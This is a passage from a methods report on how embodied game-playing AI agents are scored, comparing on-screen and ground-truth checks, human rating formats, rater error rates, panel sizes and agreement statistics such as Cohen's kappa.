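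Third, many more tasks are now chains of instructions. The agent gets the next instruction once the check has registered the previous step, and the episode counts as a success only if every step succeeds. This rules out agents that can do each step from a convenient starting point but finish it badly placed for the next one, for example with a menu still open. Chains are also closer to how a person would use the agent.

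Chains are much harder than single tasks. An agent that completes each step 80% of the time, independently of the others, completes a chain of five only 33% of the time. The check's errors compound too. If it recognises 95% of completed steps, it accepts only 77% of perfectly executed five-step chains. The agent never gets the next instruction if the check misses a message, and gets it too early if the check reports a false success, in which case it may have to craft an axe without any wood.

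*SIMA 2* compares the agent's scores with those of human players, who saw all the steps of a chain at the start and were told to do them in order. Unlike the agent, they could plan ahead, so the human and agent scores on chains are not strictly comparable.

The original SIMA agent's lower score on the new evaluation is unsurprising, since the extra conditions can only remove successes and chains are harder than single tasks. But the developers also added many new tasks at the same time, and *SIMA 2* does not break down the drop by cause. We therefore can't tell how many of the agent's earlier successes were false and how much of the drop reflects harder tasks.

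### What the screen does not reveal

The most obvious gap is coverage, since many outcomes produce no message and some of SIMA's instructions, such as "take the pitchfork from the person shoveling hay", are hard to reduce to a rule about text or colours. Opening a menu or picking up an item tends to produce text, while walking down a hill does not, so an agent that is good with menus but bad at navigating could score higher on the programmatic tasks than on a representative set.

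A message can also appear when the agent has gained nothing. Suppose the agent starts with some wood, drops a piece and picks it up again. The game may announce the pickup, and the programmatic check would then return success. A ground-truth check that compares the agent's wood with what it started with would return failure, because the agent has no more than before.

Some on-screen text is hard for software to read. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), an early collection of games and browser tasks, took its reward signal from the score on the screen because each game stored its score differently in memory. Standard OCR software worked very well on ordinary fonts with clean backgrounds, but it struggled with the games' varied fonts, moving backgrounds, animations and objects that covered the text. OpenAI trained its own neural network to read the scores, but at release only 100 of the 1,000 Flash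 games had a reward function. Text recognition has improved since then, but it still can't read a number that is hidden behind another object.

A score also measures only what the game's designers chose to reward. It can show that an agent plays well, but not that it followed an instruction to collect wood.

Game updates can also break the check. A new version might move the pickup message, change its font or reword it. The check would then reject every episode, and the agent would appear to have become worse. Changing the game's language or screen resolution could have the same effect. Developers can guard against this by keeping the game at a fixed version, or by testing the check after each update on a new recording of a person doing the task.

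It is hard to say how often these problems cause wrong verdicts in games, because neither SIMA report gives the sensitivity or specificity of its programmatic checks. Researchers have measured the errors of rule-based checks for agents that use websites, and the later comparison of methods includes those results.

### Recognising whole screens

A check can also compare the entire screen with a reference image. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to measure how far agents get in ten games from the 1990s, including Doom II and Kirby's Dream Land. People who compete to finish games as fast as possible use similar software to time themselves.

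The reference images come from YouTube videos of people playing each game to the end. Each image marks a checkpoint, such as the end of a level, and has a timestamp. The method works best when a game shows the same screen to every player. In Pokémon Red, for example, the screen after a victory over a gym leader (one of the game's main opponents) is the same however the player got there.

While the agent plays, a program computes a perceptual hash of every frame. This is a short string of bits designed so that similar images have similar strings. The program counts the bits that differ between the frame's hash and each checkpoint's hash (the Hamming distance). By default, fewer than 12 differing bits count as a match. The agent's score is how far through the video its furthest checkpoint comes. The first checkpoint in Kirby's Dream Land comes 4.8% of the way through, so an agent that reaches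 only that checkpoint scores 4.8%.

This method doesn't need any text, but it can miss small details. In The Incredible Machine, a puzzle game, the only sign that the player has completed a level is a tiny picture of a textbook, which barely changes the hash of the full screen. Irrelevant differences can also prevent a match. The agent's health bar may differ from the one in the video, or the video may have a different aspect ratio. Zhang and colleagues dealt with such problems by adjusting settings by hand. For Kirby's Dream Land, they set the threshold between 6 and 8 bits. They also planned to let developers compare only part of the screen.

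False matches become more likely in long episodes, as with OCR. The benchmark's rules allow up to 226 hours of play in Pokémon Crystal, which is about 49 million frames at 60 frames per second. Because the score depends on the furthest checkpoint, a single false match with a late checkpoint could make a poor run look almost complete. This does not seem to have happened in the published runs, which were much shorter. The researchers estimated progress in the seven public games by hand, and no automatic score was higher than their estimate.

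A bigger problem in practice was that the checkpoints were too far apart. On those seven games, the average automatic score was 0.13% for GPT-4o and 0.69% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which makes Claude look about five times better. The estimates by hand were almost equal, at 1.05% and 1.07%. Claude had passed the first checkpoint in Kirby's Dream Land, while GPT-4o had stopped short of it and got no credit for the distance it had covered. GPT-4o had got further than Claude in Civilization, but this didn't count because the only checkpoint there is winning the game. Both models are long out of date, and Civilization's randomness makes the estimates there very noisy. But automatic scores can be misleading in the same way for any agents that fail before the first checkpoint or between two of them, even if every match is correct.

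### Choosing games that expose their state

Some researchers now avoid scoring from the screen. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *GameWorld* that OCR, image heuristics and learned judges add noise, which makes results hard to verify. Their benchmark has 170 tasks in 34 browser games and reads the relevant variables directly from each game, which this report counts as a ground-truth check. They call these checks noise-free. That is fair for reading the variables, but somebody still has to choose the right variables and thresholds.

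*Game2Player* (2026), a system that adapts existing games for training visual agents, accepts a game only if at least one variable comes from the game itself. A game is unsuitable if its progress can only be estimated from the screen. The system still uses the screen to test the environment before accepting a game, checking from the player's view that the picture has no defects and that every control works as described.

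This is practical for browser games, whose code researchers can often inspect and extend. It is much harder for a large commercial game, unless the developer cooperates or somebody builds an interface to it, as happened with Minecraft. For most of the games in SIMA's collection, a person has to watch the video to judge whether the agent followed an instruction that leaves no recognisable trace on the screen.

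## What do human raters see that automatic checks miss, and what mistakes do they make?

Anyone who understands the instruction can watch the video and decide whether the agent followed it, without needing a rule written in advance. But people overlook things, misread instructions and disagree about what an instruction requires.

### Tasks with no programmable success condition

The MineRL BASALT competition (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) ran at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that they deliberately chose goals that a program cannot easily recognise. All four are set in Minecraft:

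- Find a cave, without digging down from the surface.
- Build a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it. The picture is whatever the agent is looking at when it ends the episode.
- Build a pen next to a village house and get at least two animals of the same kind into it, without harming the village.
- Build a house in the style of the village, then give a short tour of it.

Researchers can read Minecraft's internal state, so a program could confirm that the agent emptied a bucket of water. But somebody would still have to define "beautiful" and "in the style of the village" before a program could check for them.

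Simple rules are also easy to satisfy without doing the task. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) reports that the organisers' baseline agent, trained to imitate human players, learned to walk up to waterfalls but typically did not create any. A check for falling water in the final frame would pass such an episode, but a person who watched all of it would see that the agent had built nothing.

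A check that also required the agent to pour out the water would still miss much of what people care about. Team GoUp's winning agent in 2022 created waterfalls at a rate closer to that of human players. But in *BEDD*, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) found that it did poorly on every other question they asked the raters, including who chose the better location and who took the better picture.

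People can also accept answers that nobody anticipated. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) tested an agent in Playhouse, a simulated house, with scripted questions such as what colour an object was. The agent scored badly on colours, partly because the script could not cover every valid answer, such as "light blue", "cyan" or "sky blue". For counting questions, correcting the scoring rule afterwards changed the score by up to 30%.

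The BASALT recordings of human players show that a rule can misjudge success even when the players are competent. Milani and colleagues counted a recording as a success if the player ended the episode by hand, rather than dying or running out of time. By this rule, 95% of the recordings were successes, including one that lasted less than two seconds and was probably a misclick. In about a sixth of the failures on the cave task (67 recordings), the player found a cave but kept exploring instead of ending the episode. These are false failures if finding a cave is enough, but the instructions also told players to quit once they were inside one.

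### Three rating formats

Researchers mostly use three formats to collect human judgements:

| Format | What the person does | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary verdict | Watches one recording and chooses success or failure | Gives a success rate | Ignores quality and near misses |
| Side-by-side comparison | Watches two recordings of the same task and picks the better one | Can separate two agents that both fail | Scores depend on which agents take part |
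| Live interaction | Gives the agent instructions and judges how it responds | Closest to real use | Slow, and every session is different |

Abi Raad and colleagues and *SIMA 2* both used binary verdicts, usually from five raters per video. The first SIMA agent's judges needed at least 16 hours of experience with the game, because a novice may not recognise the right resource or know which menu the agent needs. The judges also had to fail any episode that began with irrelevant actions.

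BASALT ranked its agents using side-by-side comparisons by human raters. In 2022, the organisers recruited raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each rater watched two videos that started from the same place in the same Minecraft world. For the waterfall task, raters first answered whether each "player" had created a waterfall. They then judged which one had moved more efficiently, chosen the better location, taken the better picture and seemed more human-like. Finally, they picked the better player overall or declared a draw, and wrote at least 100 characters to justify the choice.

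The organisers converted these choices into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system for competitive games. An agent's score rises when it wins, especially against a strong opponent, and TrueSkill also estimates how uncertain each score is. In total, 65 raters spent 273 hours making 3,049 usable comparisons, or about five minutes per comparison, at a cost of $14,849.

*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that the organisers discarded 417 answers, 12% of the total, even though raters needed at least 10,000 completed jobs with a 99% approval rate and had to pass a short quiz about Minecraft. The organisers could not have identified careless answers from the votes alone. They found them mainly through the written justifications, some of which were duplicates or had nothing to do with the videos.

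Comparing two agents can be informative even when both fail. One rater preferred an agent that hadn't finished the task because it could at least navigate, while the other couldn't climb a mountainside. Under pass/fail scoring, both would have failed. But many comparisons end in a draw. In 2022, the share of draws ranged from 28% for finding a cave to 44% for the animal pen, down from 80% in 2021. The agents had improved, but the organisers had also switched from a small group of contractors to Mechanical Turk, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

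The bigger limitation is that the scores are relative. The two human experts averaged 2.43 and 2.17 over the four tasks, GoUp's agent 0.73, and an agent that acted at random −1.35. The experts were clearly far ahead, but we can't tell from these numbers how often GoUp's agent built an acceptable house. Shah and colleagues add that scores are hard to compare between years because the agents differ. The ranking of similar agents is also noisy. They thought that repeating the 2021 evaluation could plausibly have reordered the top three teams.

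Some researchers collect more detail within an episode. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), people marked individual moments as good or bad, which shows where an episode went wrong. In one episode, the agent had to make a row of yellow fruits. It received positive marks when it picked up a yellow fruit and put it down, and a negative mark when it grabbed a red one.

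In DeepMind's Playhouse experiments, a person moved around the same simulated house as the agent, gave it instructions or asked it questions, and then reported whether the interaction had succeeded. Live interaction is the most direct test of whether an agent is useful to people, but it is slow. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports an average of about 2,200 five-minute episodes per agent, or more than 180 hours.

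Live scores can also drift because people tend to give somewhat easier instructions to agents that seem less competent. Suppose a strong agent succeeds at 90% of easy instructions and 50% of hard ones, and a weak agent at 80% and 40%. If half of the strong agent's instructions are easy, it scores 70%. If people notice the weak agent struggling and make three-quarters of its instructions easy, it also scores 70%. In this invented example, the 10-point difference at each difficulty level disappears from the overall scores, even though nobody misjudged whether an agent succeeded.

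Replacing an agent's live human partner with a recording need not change its success rate much. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) tested the same agent both ways. In one version, a person interacted with the agent live. In the other, the program replayed a person's movements and words from an earlier recording. Raters judged videos of both, so only the interaction differed. The agent succeeded in 59.0% of live episodes and 57.0% of replayed ones. One possible reason for the gap is that a live person can step out of the agent's way. But the replayed version left out instructions that need cooperation, such as asking the agent to hand something over, so the gap might be larger on those.

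### The Standardised Test Suite

In 2022, DeepMind researchers turned this replay idea into a fixed test, the Standardised Test Suite, described in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*. They wanted to keep the natural instructions people give each other, but give every agent the same ones.

First, they searched a month of recordings of one person instructing another in Playhouse. They picked ten scenarios, both easy and hard, in each of 16 categories, such as lifting objects or answering yes/no questions. None of these recordings were in the agents' training data.

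To test an agent, the program replays the start of a scenario. It shows the agent what the original player saw and forces it to take the same actions, which gives the agent the context of the conversation and puts it in the right place. At a set moment, such as just after the instruction, the agent takes over and acts for a fixed time.

The program runs each of the 160 scenarios ten times, producing 1,600 recordings per agent. The runs differ mainly because the agent chooses its actions partly at random. Repeating them shows whether the agent can do a task consistently or only succeeded once by luck.

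A rater then watches each recording and places a single marker at the first moment of success or failure. If the agent fails before it succeeds, the episode counts as a failure. One instruction was to use a pillow to touch the candle to the right of the yellow candle. In one failed attempt, the agent picked up the yellow candle and touched a cushion with it. Researchers can also use the marker to measure how quickly the agent succeeded.

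Evaluating an agent this way took less than a sixth of the human hours needed for live interaction, mainly because raters could skip through a recording and didn't have to think of instructions. The team could evaluate 5.5 times as many agents per month with 25% fewer annotators. The ranking was similar to the one from live interaction. They could also test agents that were too large to run in real time.

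The method has two important restrictions. Researchers have to restore the environment to exactly the same state each time, which is difficult in commercial games and probably impossible in the physical world. After the agent takes over, the other person stands still and says nothing, because the recorded responses would no longer fit. The suite therefore can't test two-way conversation or whether the agent can hand over an object.

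### How often raters are wrong

To monitor the raters, the team mixed in reference episodes whose correct labels it knew. The balanced accuracy of close to 90% mentioned earlier comes from these episodes. The team concluded that rating errors added little variance to the scores, but such errors can still bias a success rate.

The 2020 study instead measured how often individual verdicts matched the majority verdict on each episode, which it took as correct. For human players' attempts at following instructions or answering questions, 87.6% matched. This figure is inflated because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority. If three raters flipped coins, their verdicts would match the majority 75% of the time. The study also could not separate careless mistakes from real ambiguity, such as whether an object was close enough to another to be "near" it.

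For the Standardised Test Suite, the researchers did try to separate them. They had people attempt the same scenarios as the agents, and then reviewed a random sample of 100 attempts that raters had marked as failures:

| Who caused the failure | What happened | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Made no attempt | 25 |
| Player | Was clumsy or inattentive | 19 |
| Player | Ran out of time | 13 |
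| Player | Could not control the character | 2 |
| Annotator | Marked a success as a failure by mistake | 11 |
| Annotator | Applied the criteria very strictly | 15 |
| Annotator | Rejected an ambiguous case | 15 |

Of the 100 failures, 41 trace to the annotators, but only 11 were plain mistakes. The strict verdicts included failing a player for typing something unnecessary in the chat, or for making a row of potted plants with some on their sides. The ambiguous cases mostly involved judging colours, such as shades of pink or off-white, or counting the objects in a room when some were hard to see.

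These results allow a rough estimate of the raters' sensitivity. The average human player scored about 73%, so raters rejected about 27% of attempts. If 41% of those rejections should have been successes, the players' true success rate was about 84%, and the raters accepted 73 out of every 84 successes, a sensitivity of 87%. If only the 11 plain mistakes should have been successes, the true rate was about 76% and the sensitivity 96%. Much of the apparent error rate therefore depends on what one thinks the instruction required.

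This estimate assumes the raters never accepted a failed attempt. The researchers reviewed only failures, so the audit can't show how often raters made that mistake.

Expert players could score close to 100%. This suggests that raters make most of their errors on messy or borderline episodes, since a strict rater has little to object to when a player stands every plant upright. If so, raters judge a clumsy agent less accurately than a precise one, even when both technically complete the task, and the clumsy agent may look worse at following instructions than it is.

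### How strict standards affect the score

A success rate from strict raters can be hard to interpret without a human baseline. Abi Raad and colleagues asked people who had experience with No Man's Sky to attempt tasks ranging from "walk forward" to "use the analysis visor to identify new animals". The judges who rated the agent also rated these players under the same rules, without knowing that they were rating people.

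The experienced players succeeded in only 60% of episodes, compared with 34% for the SIMA agent and 11% for the version without language input. The agent's 34% looks less poor beside the human rate, which shows what a competent person achieves under these rules. The agent's success rate was almost halfway between that of the version without language and that of the human players.

Some of the human players' failures would not ordinarily count as failures. One player, told to "recharge the mining beam", seems to have failed for opening the starship menu first. Another, told to "mine oxygen", entered analysis mode unnecessarily, which a user who wanted oxygen would probably not mind. The judges also disagreed about some of the more ambiguous tasks, so even a perfect player might not score 100%.

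It was sensible not to tell judges whether a player was a human or an agent, because they might otherwise have judged humans more leniently. Experienced judges might still have guessed, since humans often move differently from agents.

A strict rule may also affect people and agents differently. People like to look around and check menus, while an agent trained on short instructions may go straight to the task. A more lenient rule could therefore widen the gap between their scores, or narrow it if the agent often wanders before it succeeds. The researchers did not publish scores under such a rule, so we don't know which effect is larger.

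Equal success rates can also hide different weaknesses. In *SIMA 2*'s tests on unfamiliar games, people more often ran out of time, while the agent more often failed because it explored poorly. For this reason, the paper warns against reading too much into direct comparisons between them.

### What a video hides

The recordings usually show the agent's point of view, so the rater can't see what happens behind the agent. Suppose an agent leads two chickens into a pen, turns away and ends the episode. If one chicken escapes after the agent turns away, the rater will probably still accept the pen. A ground-truth check could count the animals inside.

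BASALT's organisers dealt with this for the house task by instructing the agent to give a tour, turning slowly so that all the walls and the roof come into view. This helps the raters, but it makes the task harder in a way unrelated to building, and an agent that builds a good house may get a low rating because it gives a bad tour.

People also can't measure distances precisely on a screen. In the robot tests by Chu and colleagues, a drawer that was 136 mm open failed a check that required more than 140 mm. Few viewers would notice the difference. It hardly matters for an instruction such as "open the drawer", and the rater's verdict may well be better than the check's. But if the robot has to insert a part with a tolerance of a few millimetres, a rater could easily accept a failure.

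Other facts appear on screen only briefly or only in a menu. If an agent never opens its inventory, a rater may have to infer from its movements whether it has more wood than before. Raters who skip through a recording can also miss short events. Under SIMA's strict rule, a few seconds in the wrong menu can turn a success into a failure, so a rater who jumps to the end may give the wrong verdict.

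Finally, a video doesn't show why the agent did something. In the case of the accidental log, one rater may conclude that the agent was hunting the deer, while another may decide from the same ten seconds that it was heading for the log.

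## How many raters are needed?

When raters disagree about the accidental log, the obvious remedy is to ask more raters. The number needed depends on how the verdicts will be used.

Each verdict has to be right when researchers need to know whether a particular episode is safe to use as training data, or whether a checker misjudged it. When they only need an average, such as an agent's 34% success rate, one wrong verdict among hundreds does little harm, and the money for a second rating could pay for another episode instead.

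### Majority voting on one episode

Suppose each rater is right 90% of the time, about the accuracy DeepMind measured on its reference episodes, and that raters make their mistakes independently. With three raters, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly one is wrong:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 97.2%

The 3 is there because any of the three raters could be the one who is wrong. The same calculation works for larger panels and other levels of accuracy:

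| Accuracy of each rater | Three raters | Five raters | Seven raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 96.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 29.0% |

With raters who are 90% accurate, going from one rater to three prevents about seven wrong verdicts per 100 episodes. Going from three to five prevents about two more, and going from five to seven prevents less than one more. The last row shows that voting increases the number of wrong verdicts if raters are usually wrong, for example because the video is misleading.

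The 99.1% is an average over all votes, and a close vote is much less reliable than a unanimous one. A "success" rating is nine times as likely if the agent succeeded as if it failed (0.9 ÷ 0.1), so it multiplies the odds of success by 9, and a "failure" rating divides them by 9. In a 3–2 split, two ratings on each side cancel out, so the vote is only as strong as a single rating.

| Vote | Share of episodes | Majority is right |
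|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 59% | over 99.99% |
| 4–1 | 33% | 99.9% |
| 3–2 | 8% | 90% |

The agent's success rate matters too. If an agent succeeds in only 10% of episodes, the odds of success are 1 to 9 before anyone watches the video. A 3–2 vote for success raises the odds to even, and a 4–1 vote raises them to 81 to 1. Someone choosing training data from a weak agent's attempts should therefore probably discard episodes with 3–2 votes for success.

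### Stopping early

Once three of five planned raters agree, the other two can't outvote them. Researchers can therefore stop there and still get the same verdict as with five ratings. With 90% accurate raters, the first three agree in 73% of episodes, another 22% need a fourth rating, and 5% need a fifth. The average is

3 × 0.73 + 4 × 0.22 + 5 × 0.05 ≈ 3.3 ratings

This saves about a third of the ratings.

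Researchers can save more ratings by stopping as soon as one side leads by two. The first two raters agree in 82% of episodes. If they disagree, their ratings cancel out and the process starts again with two new raters. This takes 2 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 2.4 ratings on average, and the verdict is right 98.8% of the time, which is nearly as accurate as using five ratings. The rule needs an upper limit, since raters could keep disagreeing about an ambiguous episode. Researchers could mark any episode that reaches the limit as disputed.

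Both rules have a practical drawback, because raters have to work one after another. Contested episodes also get more ratings than clear ones, so a simple average over all ratings gives them too much weight.

### When raters make the same mistake

Raters who watch the same video under the same instructions are unlikely to make fully independent errors. The correlation between two raters' errors on the same episode, ρ, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the raters always err together.

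If one rating has an error variance of σ², the average of n ratings has a variance of

(σ² ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With independent raters it would be σ² ÷ n. So n correlated raters are only as good as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.3, five raters are worth 2.3 independent raters and ten are worth 2.7. No panel, however large, is worth more than 1 ÷ 0.3, or 3.3.

This formula describes the noise in an average. The accuracy of a majority vote also depends on how errors are distributed across episodes. Suppose one episode in ten is misleading, perhaps because the camera missed the decisive moment. Each rater misjudges these episodes 60% of the time and all others 4.4% of the time. Raters are then 90% accurate overall, and the correlation between their errors is about 0.3.

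In this invented example, a majority vote of three raters is right 93.0% of the time, a vote of five 93.1%, and a vote of seven 92.9%. A very large panel would be right only 90% of the time, no better than a single rater, because it would judge every normal episode correctly and every misleading one incorrectly. A second camera angle or a look at the agent's inventory would help more than extra raters.

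It isn't clear how large ρ is for videos of agents. In the audit from *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, most of the failures traced to annotators came from strict criteria or ambiguous cases, and a second annotator could easily have reached the same verdict. That suggests some correlation, but the audit doesn't measure it.

To estimate ρ, researchers need reference episodes with known answers that at least two people have rated. Two raters who are each 90% accurate would both be wrong in 1% of these episodes if their errors were independent, and in 3.7% if ρ were 0.3. In 300 reference episodes, that would be about 3 shared errors compared with about 11, so a small reference set can't give a precise estimate of ρ.

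### Instructions that divide raters

Voting works when there is a right answer that some raters miss. But when an agent gets a log by accident, raters may see the same events and still disagree about what "collect wood" requires.

If 60% of qualified raters would accept the episode, a panel of five judges it a success 68% of the time, and a panel of 101 does so about 98% of the time. The larger panel's verdict is much more repeatable, but it shows only that most raters read the instruction leniently, and the person who gave the instruction may have meant it strictly.

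The pattern of votes can help separate ambiguity from carelessness. If five raters are each 90% accurate and make mistakes independently, they split 3–2 in 8% of episodes. If raters are evenly divided about what the instruction means, they do so in 62.5%. A task with many 3–2 splits probably needs a clearer instruction or clearer criteria, though the splits could also occur because the outcome is hard to see. If the ambiguity is unavoidable, researchers can report the split.

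### More ratings or more episodes?

When the aim is an average, extra ratings compete with extra episodes for the same budget. An average success rate is noisy for two reasons. The agent succeeds in some episodes and fails in others, which is the variance between episodes. Raters also disagree about the same episode, which is the variance within episodes. With N episodes and K ratings of each, the variance of the overall average is

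(variance between + variance within ÷ K) ÷ N

Extra ratings reduce only the second term, while extra episodes reduce both. But episodes also cost money. Each one costs its own price plus K times the price of a rating, which determines how many episodes the budget allows. For a fixed budget, the variance of the average is therefore proportional to

(variance between + variance within ÷ K) × (episode cost + K × rating cost)

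After multiplying this out, only two terms depend on K. One grows in proportion to K and the other shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ K. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

K = √((episode cost ÷ rating cost) × (variance within ÷ variance between))

Suppose again that raters are 90% accurate, with independent errors, and that the agent succeeds in half of its episodes. Counting a "success" rating as 1 and a "failure" rating as 0, successful episodes have an expected rating of 0.9 and failed ones 0.1. Both are 0.4 away from the overall mean of 0.5, so the variance between episodes is 0.4² = 0.16. The variance within an episode is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The formula becomes

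K = 0.75 × √(episode cost ÷ rating cost)

One rating per episode is best if an episode costs as much as a rating, and two are best if it costs ten times as much. Five are best only if an episode costs about 44 times as much.

Collecting too many ratings per episode can waste most of the rating budget. Suppose episodes cost almost nothing and there is money for 1,000 ratings. Rating 1,000 episodes once each gives an average with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, while rating 200 episodes five times each gives 3.0 points. Rating those 200 episodes only once would give 3.5 points, so the other 800 ratings reduce the standard error by only 0.5 points.

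The best number of raters per episode is higher for weak agents. If an agent succeeds in only 5% of episodes, its episodes differ little, and most of the variation in the ratings comes from raters' mistakes. Five ratings per episode are then worthwhile if an episode costs about eight times as much as a rating. Correlated errors lower the best number, because adding raters doesn't reduce an error they all share.

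A short episode in a video game probably doesn't cost 44 times as much as a rating, although Abi Raad and colleagues note that loading each task in a commercial game is slow and costly. The ratio could be much higher for a physical robot if a person has to reset the scene after every attempt.

The same reasoning applies to repeated attempts at one task. If the aim is an average over many kinds of task, one attempt at each of ten tasks is more informative than ten attempts at one task. Abi Raad and colleagues ran one episode per task in the video games. They also averaged over three training runs, since the same training method can produce better or worse agents by chance. Adding raters cannot reduce the variation between tasks or between training runs.

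### Averaging leaves the bias

The formula above minimises noise but ignores bias. As the first section showed, 90% accurate raters give an agent with a true success rate of 10% a measured rate of 18%. Averaging five ratings per episode doesn't help, because each rating has the same bias. A majority vote does help, because the combined verdict is more accurate than a single rating:

| True success rate | Average of all ratings | Majority of three | Majority of five |
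|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 12.2% | 10.7% |
| 80% | 74% | 78.3% | 79.5% |

This can reverse the advice about episodes and raters. For the 10% agent, with a budget of 1,000 ratings and episodes again almost free, rating 1,000 episodes once each gives an average with a standard error of only 1.2 points, but it is 8 points too high. Using the majority of five ratings on each of 200 episodes raises the standard error to 2.2 points, but the average is only 0.7 points too high, so this estimate is much closer to the truth overall.

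Researchers who know their raters' sensitivity and specificity can do better by correcting the single ratings with the formula from the first section. The standard error is then about 1.5 points, with no bias. But a small mistake in either number can noticeably bias the result. If the true specificity is 90% but the researchers believe it is 91%, the corrected success rate is 11.1% instead of 10%.

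Bias matters less when only comparing two agents to see which is better. Suppose their true success rates are 40% and 50%, and each agent gets 1,000 ratings. With one rating per episode, the measured gap is 8 points, with a standard error of 2.2 points. With a majority vote of five raters on 200 episodes per agent, the gap is 9.8 points, but the standard error is about 5 points. Single ratings therefore give much stronger evidence that the second agent is better, provided raters are equally accurate on both agents.

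These choices assume that errors are independent. If raters share a mistake, majority voting leaves that part of the bias in place.

### What studies of rating budgets found

Most recent research on this trade-off uses texts instead of videos. The texts already exist, so the studies count only the cost of ratings. When episodes are free, one rating per episode is always best under the formula above.

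*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared machine translation evaluations that used the same number of ratings in different ways, and checked how often a repeat of each study would rank the systems in the same order. Rating each document once consistently gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

Subjective questions, such as how toxic a comment is on a five-point scale, need more ratings per item. They have no single right answer, so the truth about an item is the whole distribution of people's opinions, which takes many ratings to measure. For such questions, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn et al., 2024) found that even 5 to 10 ratings per item are too few for many common metrics, and that with a fixed budget it can be better to collect as many as 100.

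In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) tested both goals in the same simulation. They fitted a statistical model to existing ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive texts and job-related tweets, then simulated human ratings and the answers of two AI models. One model's answers came from the same distribution as the human ratings, while the other's had noise added. They varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000, and the number per item from 1 to 500, to find how many it takes to detect that the first model is better.

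The result depended mostly on the metric. One metric, accuracy, compares a model's most common answer with the most common human answer. Another, total variation, compares the full distributions of answers. These were the smallest budgets that gave a statistically significant result at one noise level, and the best number of ratings per item at that budget:

| Ratings data | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: per item |
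|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive texts | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, 5 categories | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, 12 categories | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For accuracy, one or two ratings per item were best except for the question with 12 possible answers, which least resembles a verdict of success or failure. Extra ratings per item could make a comparison much less reliable. In one comparison with a total of 2,500 ratings of toxic comments, the better model had the higher accuracy in 86% of simulations with one rating per item, 70% with five, and 41% with 100, when there were only 25 items.

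Korn and Welty (2026) write in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google Research, that researchers who want to capture the range of opinion often need more than ten raters, and that the usual one to five are often too few. For measuring agreement with the majority, they recommend adding items rather than raters. An agent's success rate is usually closer to the second case, unless the instruction is something like "build a beautiful waterfall".

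This evidence is only indirect for embodied agents. Pandita and colleagues had no budget to test their recommendations on newly collected ratings, and the AI models in their simulations gave several answers per item, whereas an agent in a single recorded episode does not. They also found that the best K depends on the statistical test. For total variation, confidence intervals were narrowest with one to eight ratings per item, while the best K for significance tests was in the dozens or hundreds.

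Side-by-side comparisons need many judgements when the agents are similar. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) shows that whether a comparison can detect a preference depends on the number of judgements multiplied by the average squared margin of preference, where the margin is the distance from an even split. Halving the margin therefore quadruples the number of judgements needed. By a standard calculation, researchers need about 800 judgements for an 80% chance of detecting that raters prefer one agent 55% of the time, and over 3,000 for 52.5%.

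### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement between two raters is the share of episodes on which they give the same verdict, but this share can be high by chance. If both raters reject almost every episode, they will agree most of the time even if neither watches the videos.

Agreement statistics correct for this. Suppose two raters, A and B, judge the same 20 episodes:

| | B: success | B: failure | Total |
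|---|---|---|---|
| A: success | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| A: failure | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 4 | 16 | 20 |

They agree on 18 episodes, or 90%. A accepts 30% of episodes and B accepts 20%. If they chose at random at those rates, they would both accept 6% of episodes and both reject 56%, so they would agree on 62%. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

κ = (0.90 − 0.62) ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 0.74

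A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Cohen's kappa only works for two raters. Fleiss' kappa allows any fixed number of ratings per episode, and the raters can differ between episodes. It counts the pairs of raters who agree. Five raters form ten pairs, of which six agree in a 4–1 split and four in a 3–2 split. It calculates chance agreement from a single overall success rate. In the table, 10 of the 40 ratings are successes, so chance agreement is 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5%, and kappa is 0.73.

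Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement, which is 10% in the table, with the disagreement expected by chance. Two ratings drawn at random from the 40 would differ with probability 2 × (10 ÷ 40) × (30 ÷ 39) = 38.5%, so alpha is 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.385 = 0.74. Alpha's main advantage is that it allows different numbers of ratings per episode and, on a scale from 1 to 5, can treat a disagreement between 4 and 5 as smaller than one between 1 and 5.

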